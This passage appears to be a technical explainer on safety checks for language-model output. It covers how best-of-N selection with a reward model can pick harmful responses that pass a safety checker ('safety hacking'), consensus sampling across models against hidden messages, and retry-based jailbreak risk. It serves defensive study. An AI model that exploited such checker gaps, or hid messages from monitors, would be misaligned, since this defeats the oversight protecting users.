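Many systems generate several responses and choose the best. *Constrained best-of-N* draws $N$ responses, discards those that fail a safety checker and returns the remaining one with the highest score from a reward model. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that raising $N$ can make this method less safe. They define *safety hacking* as selecting a response that passes the checker but is harmful.

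The checker lets in a few harmful responses, and the reward model may then prefer them, perhaps because they answer the request more fully. For a given reward level $t$, let $A$ be the probability that one sample is safe, passes the checker and scores above $t$. Let $B$ be the same probability for harmful samples that pass. The method certainly picks a harmful response if at least one of them scores above $t$ and no safe one does, so

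$$P(\text{safety hacking})\ \ge\ (1-A)^N-(1-A-B)^N.$$

If 1% of samples are harmful, pass the checker and outscore every safe response, then $A=0$ and $B=1\%$. The probability of safety hacking is then at least 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that this probability approaches 100% as $N$ grows whenever harmful responses sufficiently outnumber safe ones at the highest rewards. Specifically, there must be reward levels, which may depend on $N$, at which $NA$ tends to zero and $NB$ grows without limit.

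High average accuracy in the checker and the reward model doesn't prevent this. Suppose the checker wrongly passes only the string 7309, and the reward model scores it highest. The uniform toy model generates that string once in 10,000 samples on average. Best-of-N returns it 2.5% of the time with 256 candidates and 63% of the time with 10,000.

In the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B generated 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, and a separate classifier labeled the harmful ones. When the Beaver project's reward model ranked the candidates, the share of selected responses that were harmful rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell from 9.1% to 6.8%. The candidates and the filter's decisions were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. With 256 candidates, prompts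 where every response that passed the filter was harmful accounted for only 1.6 percentage points of either share.

More candidates are therefore dangerous only under some reward models, and testing the whole combination at the $N$ in use shows whether they are. The rate fell up to 256 candidates but may not keep falling beyond that. The classifier that defined harm also makes errors. The theory covers only independent candidates, so it doesn't directly apply to a search that builds on earlier ones, such as InferenceGuard.

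One remedy is to limit how strongly the selection can favour a few responses. Let $\kappa$ be the harmful share of responses that pass the checker. Let $C$ be the average, over the responses the method selects, of how many times likelier each one is than in a random choice among those that pass. Then

$$P(\text{safety hacking})\ \le\ \kappa+\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)},$$

whatever the number of candidates. With $\kappa=1\%$ and $C=2$, the ceiling is about 11%. A random choice has $C=1$ and a risk of $\kappa$, but it gives up the benefit of ranking. The remedy is not always an improvement. With the Skywork reward model, the limited selection returned harmful responses 8.7% of the time, more than best-of-N did.

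### Consensus sampling across models

Some harms are invisible in the finished text, such as a hidden message or a subtle security flaw in code. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, rely on agreement between models in place of a checker. The software has $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round it does the following:

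1. It picks a model at random and draws a complete response.
2. It calculates the probability of that response under all $k$ models.
3. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$.

After $R$ rounds without an acceptance, it refuses. A response that only one model would write has a low chance of acceptance.

The method guarantees that $P(H)$ is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. In one round, the probability of drawing and accepting a particular response equals the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, which is at most its average probability under the $s$ safest models. Summing this bound over all harmful responses gives the average risk of those models, and $R$ rounds multiply it by at most $R$.

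One example uses three toy models, two uniform and one that memorised the code, with $s=2$. A model picked at random leaks the code 22% of the time. Consensus sampling with five rounds leaks it 0.017% of the time, below the guaranteed maximum of 0.05%. The software refuses 40% of the time with one round and 1% with five.

These refusal rates are low because the models overlap a great deal on four digits. Two language models rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap may shrink exponentially with length, in which case the software would almost always refuse. The method is therefore better suited to short or tightly constrained answers. It also needs several models that are safe on the given prompt, and some jailbreaks work on many models. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its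 pictures. Consensus sampling returned none of those pictures, and with four rounds it never refused, but 30 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5%.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the method. It proposes excluding models that appear unsafe on a task. The ceiling of $R$ times the average risk should still hold under such an attack, because its proof makes no assumption about the other models.

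### Delay and refusals

The main drawback of holding a response back until it has been checked is the delay. At 50 tokens a second, a user sees nothing of a 500-token answer for ten seconds, plus the time the check takes. Drawing several candidates in parallel adds little delay but multiplies the computation, while drawing them one after another multiplies the wait.

Checking only the complete response often causes fewer mistaken refusals than checking repeatedly during generation, because the checker has one chance to raise a false alarm instead of hundreds. Guards trained on partial text narrow this gap, but the complete text still gives any checker the most information.

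Holding back a response until it has been checked seems better for short answers, for text that goes to another program instead of a reader, and wherever a single leak of harmful text would be serious. For ordinary chat, a product could hold back only the responses to prompts that a classifier marks as risky. Only the streaming guard would then check responses to the other prompts.

### From one response to many

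A low limit on the risk from one response still allows a high risk over many. Risks accumulate over independent responses as hazards do over tokens, so a 0.1% risk per response becomes a 63% chance of at least one harmful response in 1,000. Adding up the risks gives an upper limit even when the responses are not independent, but the true chance can then be much lower. For example, if 0.1% of prompts always lead to harm and the others never do, choosing one prompt at random and sending it 1,000 times gives only a 0.1% chance of harm.

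A checker is also weaker when users can retry. In the jailbreak example above, allowing one attempt and then refusing produced a harmful response 5% of the time. If the software treats each request separately, a user who sends the same prompt 20 times has a 64% chance of getting a harmful response. The provider therefore has to count failures per user or per conversation.

A product that gives millions of responses needs a risk per response far below what ordinary tests can confirm. To keep the chance of any harmful response in a million below 1%, that risk has to be about one in 100 million. Supporting that figure by direct sampling would require testing about 300 million responses and finding none harmful. A bound on single responses also does not cover cases where several responses are each acceptable but harmful together.
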